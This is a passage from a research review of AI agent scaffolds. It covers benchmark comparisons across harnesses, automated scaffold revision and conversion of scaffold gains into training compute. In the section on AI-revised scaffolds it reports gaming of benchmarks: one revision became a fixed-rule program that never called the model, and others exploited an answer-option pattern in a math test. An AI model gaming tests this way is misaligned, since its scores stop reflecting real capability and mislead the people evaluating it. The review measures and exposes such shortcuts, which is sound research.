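The risk is greater when software searches for the best scaffold automatically. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites a scaffold's code and keeps what works. Its scaffold for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 74.7% for a good scaffold written by hand, a difference of about one and a half tasks out of 89. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the automatically written scaffold scored 37.6%, the next best scored 35.5%, and mini-SWE-agent scored 29.8%.

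Zheng and colleagues used the same method to improve a scaffold called GenericAgent. As in the original set-up, they let the system learn from the same 350 problems they later used to score it. This raised GenericAgent's score with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 71.5% to 74.9%. They caution that comparing it with the other scaffolds is unfair, because those had no such practice. Even with this advantage, GenericAgent scored lower than Hermes, a general-purpose scaffold that reached 81.7% with the same model.

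Outsiders may also be unable to reproduce a leading result. Another scaffold, ForgeCode, scored 81.8% with Opus 4.6 on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, but the *Meta-Harness* researchers could not reach that score with ForgeCode's public code. They suspect that the published score depends on unreleased components.

### Time limits and spending

Some scaffolds score higher only because they work faster. In the Terminal-Bench audit by Buchanan and colleagues, Codex and Terminus 2 scored up to 29.9 points apart, but the gap closed with a larger budget.

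*How good is your harness?* used the same benchmark, so part of the scaffold effect it measured may be a difference in speed. The audit also found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, such as instructions that demanded too much or checks that missed errors. Fixing them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents tested, so the defects probably explain little of the difference between scaffolds.

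Time and spending do not explain every gap between scaffolds. In Starace's experiment, the two scaffolds with a planning step were usually more accurate than ReAct on the harder questions while doing less work. ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the scaffold with three roles and 6.4 for the one that planned everything first. It also took longer and produced more text. Letting the other two do as much work as ReAct would not have narrowed the gap unless the extra work made their answers worse.

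Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result either. In Harness-Bench, running GPT-5.6 Sol with Nanobot cost almost three times as much as running it with OpenClaw, and fully completed fewer tasks. In the revised *Claw-SWE-Bench* results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the cost of running all 350 problems ranged from $12 to $99, depending on the scaffold. Hermes scored highest and cost $36, while ZeroClaw cost $99 and scored 5.6 points lower.

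### What the scaffold can supply

Scaffolds help most when the model could do the task but lacks something software can provide, such as a way to search a long record or a reminder to hand in the result. Wang and colleagues tested Gemma4-26B, a small open model, on medical tasks of this kind and on others that were too hard for it. One group of tasks asked a question about a patient history too long for the model to read in one call, and switching the scaffold from ZeroClaw to Codex raised its score from 49% to 77%. Another group required long pieces of work, such as screening hundreds of clinical trials for ones that a patient could join, and the model scored 1% in both scaffolds.

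Wang and colleagues also found that scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good their answers were on questions they all answered. A scaffold can raise the score a lot by preventing crashes, empty replies and unfinished work, even if it doesn't improve the model's reasoning.

Ríos-García and colleagues tested a more extreme kind of help by giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt at the same task. On routine work, such as training a program to predict a material's properties, one or two steps were enough to improve the result. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. An ordinary scaffold gives agents much less information about the task than that, so scaffolds may add little on problems where the model's reasoning is the main obstacle.

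At the other extreme, a scaffold can complete nearly all of a task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable server. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records, so the data was identical for every model. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and checked the records against the correct ones, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The original scaffold made the two weakest models look as capable as the strongest only because programmers had already solved this particular problem, and it would not help either model with a different one.

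### Matching the scaffold to the model

The additive model described earlier, in which a scaffold adds the same amount to every model, fails in most of these experiments. Starace's three-role scaffold beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models on the harder questions, excluding faulty runs. For Gemini and GPT-5.5 it led by about 6 and 2 points, which chance could explain. On HAL, a scaffold for web research made some models better at GAIA and others worse. Pairs of models ranked in the same order under both scaffolds only about 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

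The most extreme case in Harness-Bench is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. But Goose was the best of the seven scaffolds for GPT-5.6 Terra. Yao and colleagues examined pairs of Qwen runs and found that the model had trouble choosing the right tools and sometimes failed to continue the task after recovering from an access problem.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four scaffolds with up to four models on six benchmarks. The ranking of scaffolds changed from model to model and from benchmark to benchmark. They also recorded whether each run ended normally with a result that the test could grade, correct or not. The scaffold with the most such runs was sometimes not the one that solved the most tasks.

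The best of a model's seven scores will be partly luck that won't repeat on new tasks, so it can overstate the benefit of finding the right scaffold for that model. To check this, Yao and colleagues chose a scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tested the choice on another. Compared with using one good scaffold for every model, this changed average scores by no more than 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. The benefit was far smaller than the gaps between the best and worst scaffolds suggest.

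Harness-Bench also provides evidence on Starace's rejected prediction. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76, where −1 would mean an exactly reversed order. Leaving out Qwen3.8-27B weakened the correlation only to −0.67. This evidence is broader than Starace's, which came from five models, and it suggests that stronger models are usually less sensitive to the scaffold. But the pattern has exceptions and depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Harness-Bench, but its share of fully completed tasks varied by 9.1 points between scaffolds.

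### What a gap on one date can show

If a model scores 50% in one scaffold and 70% in another, the higher score is better evidence of what the model can do. The gap shows how far an evaluator using only the weaker scaffold could have underestimated it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result to estimate a model's maximum capability. Rerunning the best scaffold on new tasks would remove the part of its lead that came from luck. The result would still be a lower bound, because somebody may write a better scaffold.

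The gap between scaffolds does not measure scaffold progress. For a fixed model and budget, the gap on one date is

best score today − worst score today

while scaffold progress over a year is

best score today − best score a year ago

The gap between today's best and worst scaffolds does not measure how much scaffolds have improved. Suppose today's scaffolds score between 50% and 70% with some model, and the best scaffold a year ago also scored 70%. The gap is 20 points, but the best score has not risen. If instead every scaffold scored 50% a year ago and 70% today, the gap is zero even though scores rose by 20 points. A large gap can persist for years because people keep using poor scaffolds, and a small one can mean that everyone has adopted the same improvement.

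The gap also doesn't show how much more scaffolds could improve. Good scaffolds may get similar scores because they have reached the model's limit, or because their developers have all missed the same idea. Gundlach and colleagues say that HAL has too little data over time to show how fast scaffolds have improved or how much further they could go.

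## Are scaffolds improving, and do their gains survive the next model?

To measure how fast scaffolds improve, researchers have to run scaffolds from successive dates with the same model, tasks and inference budget, and few have done so. In the largest such experiment, performance showed no clear improvement across 35 releases of one coding scaffold. By contrast, as models improved, scores with a simple, nearly unchanged scaffold rose by about 20 points in less than a year.

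Measuring the rate of scaffold improvement also requires repeated runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents built programs to predict late flights. Switching to a larger model from the same family improved the results by about one standard deviation of the variation between identical runs. If that variation follows a bell curve, comparing one run from each model would give the wrong ranking about a quarter of the time. A new scaffold release might improve results by half as much, and detecting that reliably would take about 60 runs of each version.

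### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding scaffold, with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 runs. The researchers hosted the model themselves so that nobody could update it partway through.

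The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with scores ranging from 23% to 39%. One of the earliest releases was among the best. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.208, where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before. If there were no real trend, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur by chance about 23% of the time.

Token use per task rose much more clearly, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones, an increase of over 70%. Newer releases gave the model longer instructions and called it 18% more often. These two changes compound because the scaffold resends the whole record with each call.

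The token budget was therefore not constant, and the later releases would probably look worse with a fixed number of tokens. Each task did have a fixed time limit of ten minutes, which may have hurt the later releases by cutting off their longer runs.

The experiment could easily have missed a steady rise of three or four points over the whole series, because the releases' scores varied over a 16-point range. Two runs of the same release on the same task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, which implies that chance typically moves a release's score by about 2.5 points. That is too little to explain the whole range, so some releases probably were better than others.

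The choice of model matters too. If Qwen Code's developers adapted later releases to newer models, an older model would benefit less from those releases. Christiano wanted to measure this kind of adaptation separately in chess engines. Qwen Code is also a single product, so other scaffolds may have improved while it did not.

The way people develop scaffolds may explain part of the result. Qwen Code's developers put out about ten releases a week, including previews. Its more than 300 automated tests check whether the software works, but none measures how many tasks the agent completes. One release passed every check even though it used 52% more tokens than the previous one to solve the same share of tasks. Stockfish's developers, by contrast, test whether a change makes the chess engine stronger by running thousands of games.

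Public leaderboard entries provide a few more before-and-after comparisons. Liu and colleagues found five pairs of model and scaffold that teams had submitted more than once to SWE-bench Verified. The gaps between a pair's best and worst entries were 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 problems out of 500. The largest was for epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gain of 23 percentage points under the same model name. Scaffold work can evidently produce large gains, but the later entries may also have used larger budgets.

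### One simple scaffold, successive models

The reverse experiment keeps the scaffold and changes the model. Mini-SWE-agent suits this well because it gives the model a shell and almost nothing else. The maintainers of SWE-bench say they make general fixes to it but do not tune it for higher scores. These are results for Anthropic's models from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026):

| Model in mini-SWE-agent | All 500 tasks | Tasks that take people 1–4 hours | Tokens per task |
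|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 31% | 1.36 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 40% | 1.04 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 43% | 1.20 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 74% | 1.61 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 90% | 1.09 million |

Opus 5 used about as many tokens as Opus 4.5, but its solve rate was 20.6 points higher, so a larger token budget does not explain the gain. On the longer tasks, its solve rate was more than double that of Opus 4.5.

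An earlier pair of results shows a similar rise. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a smaller set of the same problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 54% in the SWE-agent scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, solved 72% in the same scaffold.

Some of this may not be greater skill. The problems and their solutions were already public on GitHub when SWE-bench appeared in 2023, so newer models may have seen some of the solutions in training. The scaffold has also changed a little, and SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable. Version 1 searches the model's text for a command to run, while version 2 relies on the model to request a tool in a standard format.

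### How scaffold functions move into models

That change to mini-SWE-agent is a small example of a wider pattern. Scaffold code used to find the command in the model's reply. Developers now train models to produce the command as a structured request, so the scaffold doesn't have to search for it.

Step-by-step reasoning is the best-known case. Early users of language models got better answers through chain-of-thought prompting, which meant telling the model to work through a problem before answering or showing it worked examples. These prompts were part of the scaffold. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way without being told to. Guo and colleagues divide agent design into four phases, with chain-of-thought prompting in the first and training such skills into models in the latest.

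This training often takes place in settings like those where the agent will work. The Qwen team, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says it trained its coding model Qwen3-Coder with reinforcement learning on tasks that required many rounds of tool use, using a system that could run 20,000 separate environments at once. The announcement also explained how to run the model in Claude Code, so the team evidently expected the model's skills to carry over to another company's scaffold.

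When a model is trained to do what a scaffold used to do, the skill may carry over only partly to other scaffolds. *DCAS* (2026) trained models to do planning that a scaffold had previously supplied. Each of the fine-tuned models performed worse than before in at least one scaffold it had not been trained on, and their scores varied more between scaffolds than the original models' scores did.

A model can also come to depend on a particular tool. In the newsletter *AI Realist*, msukhareva describes a developer's attempt to reproduce a small Qwen model's published score of 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro. The model scored about 28% with only a shell and 50.7% once the developer added a file-editing tool. If Qwen trained the model with such a tool, part of the 23-point difference comes from removing something the model had learned to rely on.

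These transfers make it hard to keep separate accounts of model and scaffold progress. Suppose a scaffold that makes a plan before each task raises an old model's score from 40% to 55%. The developer then trains a new model on successful runs from that scaffold:

| Hypothetical scores | Simple scaffold | Planning scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model, trained to plan | 60% | 62% |

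With the old model, the planning scaffold was worth 15 points. With the new model it is worth two, although the agent still plans. A researcher who tests both models in the simple scaffold will credit the new model with 20 points, while one who uses the planning scaffold will credit it with seven. A forecaster who adds the scaffold's 15 points and the model's 20 to the original 40% will predict 75%, when the true score is 62%. The missing 13 points are the interaction:

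62 − 60 − 55 + 40 = −13

The mini-SWE-agent results are like the simple-scaffold column. They measure model progress correctly for that scaffold, but some of the rise probably comes from newer models doing for themselves what better scaffolds already did for older models. Agents that already had good scaffolds may have improved less.

There are few real examples of a scaffold's lead carrying over to a new model. In the SWE-bench entries, epam-ai-run kept about half of its lead over SWE-agent when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, though different teams made these entries.

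### Scaffolds that AI systems revise

AI systems can now do some of the work of improving scaffolds. In the usual method, which leaves the weights of the agent's model unchanged, the agent first attempts a set of practice tasks. A model then reads the records and scores, looks for causes of failure, and edits the scaffold's prompts, tools or code. The agent retries the same tasks with the revised scaffold, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the software keeps the version with the highest score.

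Models can produce better scaffolds when they have more time to revise them. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), two models revised scaffolds for 24, 36 or 48 hours, and both achieved higher overall scores with more time.

But the score can rise for reasons other than a better design. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, pointed out that the cycle gives an agent many attempts at the same tasks. They compared it with simpler uses of the same budget on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line test. Each method had five rounds. The scores are averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

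| Use of the budget | Score when the agent cannot see test results | Tasks solved in at least one round when it can |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt, then four revisions of the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold revised for the whole set of tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the original scaffold scored about 68%. Revising one scaffold for all tasks did worse than both simpler methods in every column. Revising the scaffold separately for each task did almost as well as the best method.

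A revised scaffold may have an advantage that the comparison leaves out, because people can reuse it on new tasks without repeating the search. To test this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues revised scaffolds on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The original and revised scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but it gives no sign of a large one.

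Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, looked for the sources of such gains. They divided the rise in score, ΔS, into three parts:

ΔS = O + T + G

Researchers can split a revised scaffold's gain on a benchmark into three parts. The first comes from shortcuts that work only on that benchmark, measured by how far the revised scaffold's score falls when researchers disable them. The second comes from extra computation, measured by how much the original scaffold gains when given the revised scaffold's inference budget. The remainder is an upper limit on the gain from better design, because the researchers may have missed some shortcuts. On software problems, for example, one small Qwen model gained 27.1 points. Shortcuts and extra computation each explained 23% of the gain, leaving at most 54%, or about 15 points, for better design.

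Of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and revision method tested, 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, so at most 32% came from other causes.

Some revisions raised scores through shortcuts. On a simulation of household chores, one revised scaffold raised a tiny model's score from zero to 100%, but it had become a 503-line program of fixed rules that never called the model. In a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 practice questions included an option stating that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was always correct, and all three revision methods found this pattern.

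New questions from the same benchmark may not expose a shortcut. In the mathematics test, the held-out questions had the same pattern. With a revised scaffold, one model correctly answered all 53 questions that contained the special option, but only 22 of the other 71.

The results for software problems were more encouraging. In the five cases with significant gains, shortcuts and extra computation explained less than half of the improvement. But in two of those five, the revised scaffold did worse than the original on new problems, so gains that seem to come from better design don't always carry over.

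Unfamiliar games gave much better results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents revise their own scaffolds while playing the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, with a limit of 2,000 actions. The comparison agents had the same limit and could improve their play but not their scaffold. Scores, which also reward using few actions, were as follows:

| Model | Fixed scaffold | Agent can revise its memory | Agent can revise the whole scaffold |
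|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools that compared successive images or recorded how one state of a game led to another. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. In a separate test with five longer games and a 12-hour limit, revising the scaffold raised average scores from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

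Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the games left more room for improvement, required more adaptation and gave more detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, a shell and a basic prompt may already be enough for most tasks the models can do.

The game results show that a model can get much more out of a fixed number of actions when it can change its own tools. Much of this gain is attributable to the model, because code that a model writes during a run counts as the model's work. Each agent adapted its scaffold to the game it was playing, so the results do not show that agents found a generally better scaffold.

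### Will scaffolds matter less or more?

Some expect better models to need less help from scaffolds. Models have taken over functions that scaffolds once supplied, and simple scaffolds now do well with strong models. In Vals AI's results, Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. But Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own scaffolds, cost less than half as much per task, so they may still do better on a small budget.

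Opus 5 already scores 97% on this benchmark, so a better scaffold could add at most three percentage points. The same scaffold might help much more on tasks that the model usually fails.

The other expectation is that stronger models will make better use of elaborate scaffolds. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, being free to revise the whole scaffold added 34 points for Opus 4.8, the stronger player, and 17 for GPT-5.6 Terra. But in relative terms both gained about 80%, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

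Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds are more likely to stay as important as they are now, or become more so, than to lose importance because future models make the tools they need as they go. Live-SWE-agent (2025), a scaffold for software problems, already works somewhat like the second possibility, since it starts the model with basic tools such as a shell and lets it write others during the task.

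Models still have trouble building a complete scaffold. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write a coding scaffold from a detailed specification. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced scaffolds that passed 53% of 328 tests on average. The tests checked whether features worked as specified, not whether the scaffold helped an agent solve more tasks. Still, the result suggests that AI systems could improve scaffolds considerably faster once they become more reliable at this kind of engineering.

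The two expectations are compatible. A particular scaffold's lead often shrinks when a new model arrives, while new scaffolds add the most on tasks the new model still cannot do well alone. The evidence so far fits this pattern better than a steady rise or fall in scaffolds' importance, but it comes mostly from coding and games.

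## How can a scaffold gain be converted into training compute?

Researchers convert a scaffold's benefit into training compute by estimating how many times as much training compute the model would need to do as well without the scaffold. This multiple, called the compute-equivalent gain, puts scaffolds on the same scale as the compute figures already used in forecasts and rules. Techniques from 2023 and earlier usually each improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, but a plausible change in one assumption can change such an estimate tenfold.

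### Finding the equivalent training run

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate the gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the scaffold.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the scaffold.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to score p* without the scaffold.
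4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

The method assumes that developers trained every model compute-optimally, which means splitting compute between model size and training data in the way that gives the best result.

The third step is the hard one, because nobody trains a new model just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues mostly used published scores for existing models of different sizes. If a small model with the technique beats a large one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small one's. For example, chain-of-thought prompting raised some mathematics scores of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute, and the gain was about nine.

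### The 2023 survey

The survey covered tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on better data. Some of these techniques change only the software around the model, while others also change its weights:

| Technique | What changes | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing solved examples in the prompt | Software | over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
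| Chain-of-thought prompting | Software | about 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS agent | Software | over 10 on programming problems | none | about 80 times |
| Toolformer, which learns to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Software and weights | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Checking 100 answers with a second trained model | Software and a second model | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
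| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Weights | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues could measure improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and any further training typically used less than 1% of the original run's compute. The highest figures probably exaggerate the usual benefit, because researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well and have more reason to include a larger model in the comparison when their technique beats it.

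LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) adapts the tree search used in game engines. The agent tries several actions, tests its code, and uses the results to decide which attempt to continue. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

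But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem. Forethought suggested that ten times the computation per task is worth half to one order of magnitude of pre-training. At that rate, the extra computation alone would be worth 9 to 80 times the training compute. The result therefore shows what LATS can do with a large compute budget, but it is little evidence of whether its design is better than simpler ways of using the same amount of computation.

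### A worked conversion

When no larger model matches the score, researchers have to extrapolate. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several sources. GPT-3.5 scored 32 in the simple ReAct loop and 71 with LATS, a rise of 39 points. With plain prompts, GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5. If ten times the training compute always adds 15 points, then a 39-point gain is worth 39/15, or 2.6, tenfold increases:

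C′/C = 10^(39/15) = 10^2.6 ≈ 400

In general, if the scaffold adds g points and a tenfold increase in compute adds s points, the gain is 10^(g/s). Because the slope s is in the exponent, the answer is very sensitive to it:

| Points added by ten times the compute | Compute-equivalent gain of a 39-point rise |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 7,900 |
| 12 | about 1,800 |
| 15 | about 400 |
| 20 | about 90 |
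| 30 | about 20 |

Davidson and colleagues call the estimate of 400 very uncertain because its slope comes from only two models. The compute ratio between those models is uncertain too. The estimate would be 66 if GPT-4 used five times as much compute as GPT-3.5, and about 2,400 if it used twenty times as much. The straight line also cannot continue far, since two more tenfold increases in compute would take the score from 71 to an impossible 101.

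The same method gave even stranger results for the model trained on cleaned scientific papers. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the line implied that the further training improved performance as much as using 1,700 times the training compute would. The multiple rose to 1.2 million when the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

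Choosing a different family of models can also change the slope. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then estimated how quickly better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, using slopes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The first generation implied a fivefold reduction each year, the second fourfold, and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. Their central estimate was sixfold. These estimates concern progress in training rather than in scaffolds, but the calculation divides by a slope in the same way.

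A poorly trained comparison model causes a similar error. PaLM-540B had too little training data for its size, so its score understates what that much compute could achieve and makes chain-of-thought prompting look more valuable than it is. In later tests with models closer to the ideal balance of size and training data, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting was only about 1.5 on several tasks, compared with about nine in the original results.

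### Gains that change with the size of the model

If a scaffold helps a large model more than a small one, two reasonable definitions of its compute-equivalent gain give different answers. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 40% alone and 50% with a scaffold, and that ten times the compute adds 10 points without the scaffold and 15 points with it. The first definition is how much more compute an unaided model would need to match the scaffolded score. It would need 10^26 FLOP to score 50%, so the gain is 10. The second definition is how much compute the scaffold saves at the unaided score of 40%. With the scaffold, each tenfold cut in compute lowers the score by 15 points, so the developer could reach 40% with about 4.6 times less compute, and the gain is 4.6.

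Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from a training algorithm as a function of compute instead of a single number. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, and they estimate that at 2017 compute levels it was equivalent to using about 77 times the compute. The gain from a scaffold technique can also vary with scale. For example, solved examples in the prompt helped large versions of GPT-3 a lot but small ones only a little. A gain measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about the gain on a model trained with a hundred times the compute.

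### Combining gains over time

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* lists techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023 to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. Lifland, Becker and Campos did the work for SaferAI, which assesses AI risk, to learn how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people found better ways to use it. They describe the result as incomplete and full of guesswork.

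They first adjusted each published gain to estimate its size on an "average task". For example, they judged that a web-browsing tool was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 20 on question answering, one of the task types they cared about most, but by only 8 on average.

They then discounted for overlap, because two techniques that fix the same weakness are worth less together than the product of their separate gains. Within each of five categories, they guessed how much each new technique added to the earlier ones. To combine the categories, they sorted the five totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

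total = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

By October 2023 the category totals were 169 for training data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying them gives a gain of about 860 million, while the discounted formula gives about 46,000.

The first technique in the list, from May 2020, was worth 26. The total therefore grew about 1,750-fold in just under three and a half years, or slightly less than tenfold a year. Lifland and colleagues fitted a line to all the dates and got one order of magnitude a year. They also tried other values for the overlap constant, which is 0.6 in the formula above:

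| Overlap constant | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | about 4 times |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | about 6 times |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | about 40 times |

They had very little data on combined techniques and chose 0.6 by judgement. On HotpotQA, LATS and ReAct together appeared to be worth about 1,850 times the compute, slightly more than the 1,600 times they would have expected if the two gains did not overlap. But researchers publish combinations that work, so this example may understate the usual overlap, and the training improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested did overlap substantially.

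The central rate of tenfold a year covers training techniques as well as scaffolds. The category with the largest total consists of further training, and the second largest includes techniques that train a second model to check answers.

### Rising budgets and diminishing returns

Lifland and colleagues warn that the rate is too high if the inference budget stays fixed, because newer techniques tend to use more computation. In their figures for scaffolding, the running total rose only from 6 to 7 between Parsel (December 2022) and Reflexion (March 2023), which each used about 32 times the computation of a single answer. It then jumped to 44 with LATS, which used about 168 times the computation of a single answer, a figure its developers confirmed. That is roughly double the estimate by Davidson and colleagues and above the limit of 100 that Lifland and colleagues had set for their study.

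A comparison at more similar budgets gives a slower rate. CodeT, a scaffold from July 2022, had the model write its own tests and use them to choose among about 100 programs. It raised one OpenAI model's score on HumanEval from 47% to 66%, which Lifland and colleagues estimate is equivalent to using about four times the training compute. Fifteen months later, LATS raised GPT-3.5's score from 48% to 87%, which they estimate is equivalent to about 20 times the training compute. The compute-equivalent gain therefore grew fivefold, or by nearly 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. This is only a rough check, because it compares one pair of scaffolds on one benchmark, with different models and a somewhat larger budget for LATS.

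The list also leaves out techniques that Lifland and colleagues missed or could not measure, which makes the rate too low. They expected this error to roughly cancel the effect of rising budgets, but had no measurements to confirm it.

Gains on one fixed model must also eventually run out. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any collection of techniques could make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, match GPT-4 at competitive programming. They conclude that GPT-2's maximum gain on that task is below four orders of magnitude. If gains came at one order of magnitude a year, they would have to slow within four years. This slowdown may not appear in the historical data, because researchers keep moving to newer models that respond to new techniques.

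### Where the unit fails

A large compute-equivalent gain can mean that a scaffold helps a lot, or that more training helps very little. If ten times the compute adds only one point on a task, a scaffold that adds three points has a gain of 1,000, even though three points might have no practical importance. If larger models do no better, C′ does not exist and the gain is infinite.

Tools create a similar difficulty. A model with no internet access cannot send an email, however much compute went into its training. Lifland and colleagues expect that even a much stronger model without internet access would struggle to beat GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting online. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for several of the agents they discussed and suggested comparing agent designs with each other rather than with a bare model.

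Some scaffolds may also perform computations that an unaided model cannot reproduce in a short answer. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments that trained models to do without a scaffold what a "teacher" model did with one. Models the same size as the teacher always did worse. Larger models, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed the gap, and sometimes closed it. The paper also argues formally that a scaffold running a search can exceed anything its models could express in a short answer, provided that an unproved assumption about the difficulty of search problems holds. Where a larger model closes the gap, C′ is finite and the scaffold gain can be converted into training compute. Where the limit is on what a short answer can compute, allowing a longer answer may help more than extra training.

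The definition also becomes vague for very large gains. A gain of a million refers to a training run a million times larger than the original, which nobody would do with the original algorithms and data. If developers are allowed to improve their methods, the gain depends on which improvements are allowed. Lifland and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting scores directly in most cases, especially over long periods, and using compute-equivalent gains mainly for small changes.

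Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should report the change in success rate alongside any conversion to training compute. A rise from 5% to 50% on a cyberattack task has a clear meaning even if nobody knows how quickly the success rate increases with compute.

### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train and its algorithms are four times as efficient as those of an earlier baseline, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 would raise this to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, if the two gains do not overlap.

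*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or closer to ten million-fold if improvements made after pre-training are included. Those improvements would therefore add another factor of 10 to 100, but they include further training as well as scaffolds.

If effective compute is measured by pre-training loss, a scaffold adds none, because it does not affect how well the raw model predicts text. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

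Measuring by benchmark scores can instead lead to counting scaffold progress twice. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources came from different scaffolds, so some of the sixfold yearly gain they attribute to training methods may be scaffold progress. Adding a separate scaffold gain would then count that part again.

Epoch AI adds that effective compute works poorly for models trained on the outputs of a larger model. This method, called distillation, can train a small model to a given level of skill with far less compute. But the larger model has to exist first, so a developer cannot get the same saving when training a model more capable than the larger one.

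### Conversions from 2025 and 2026

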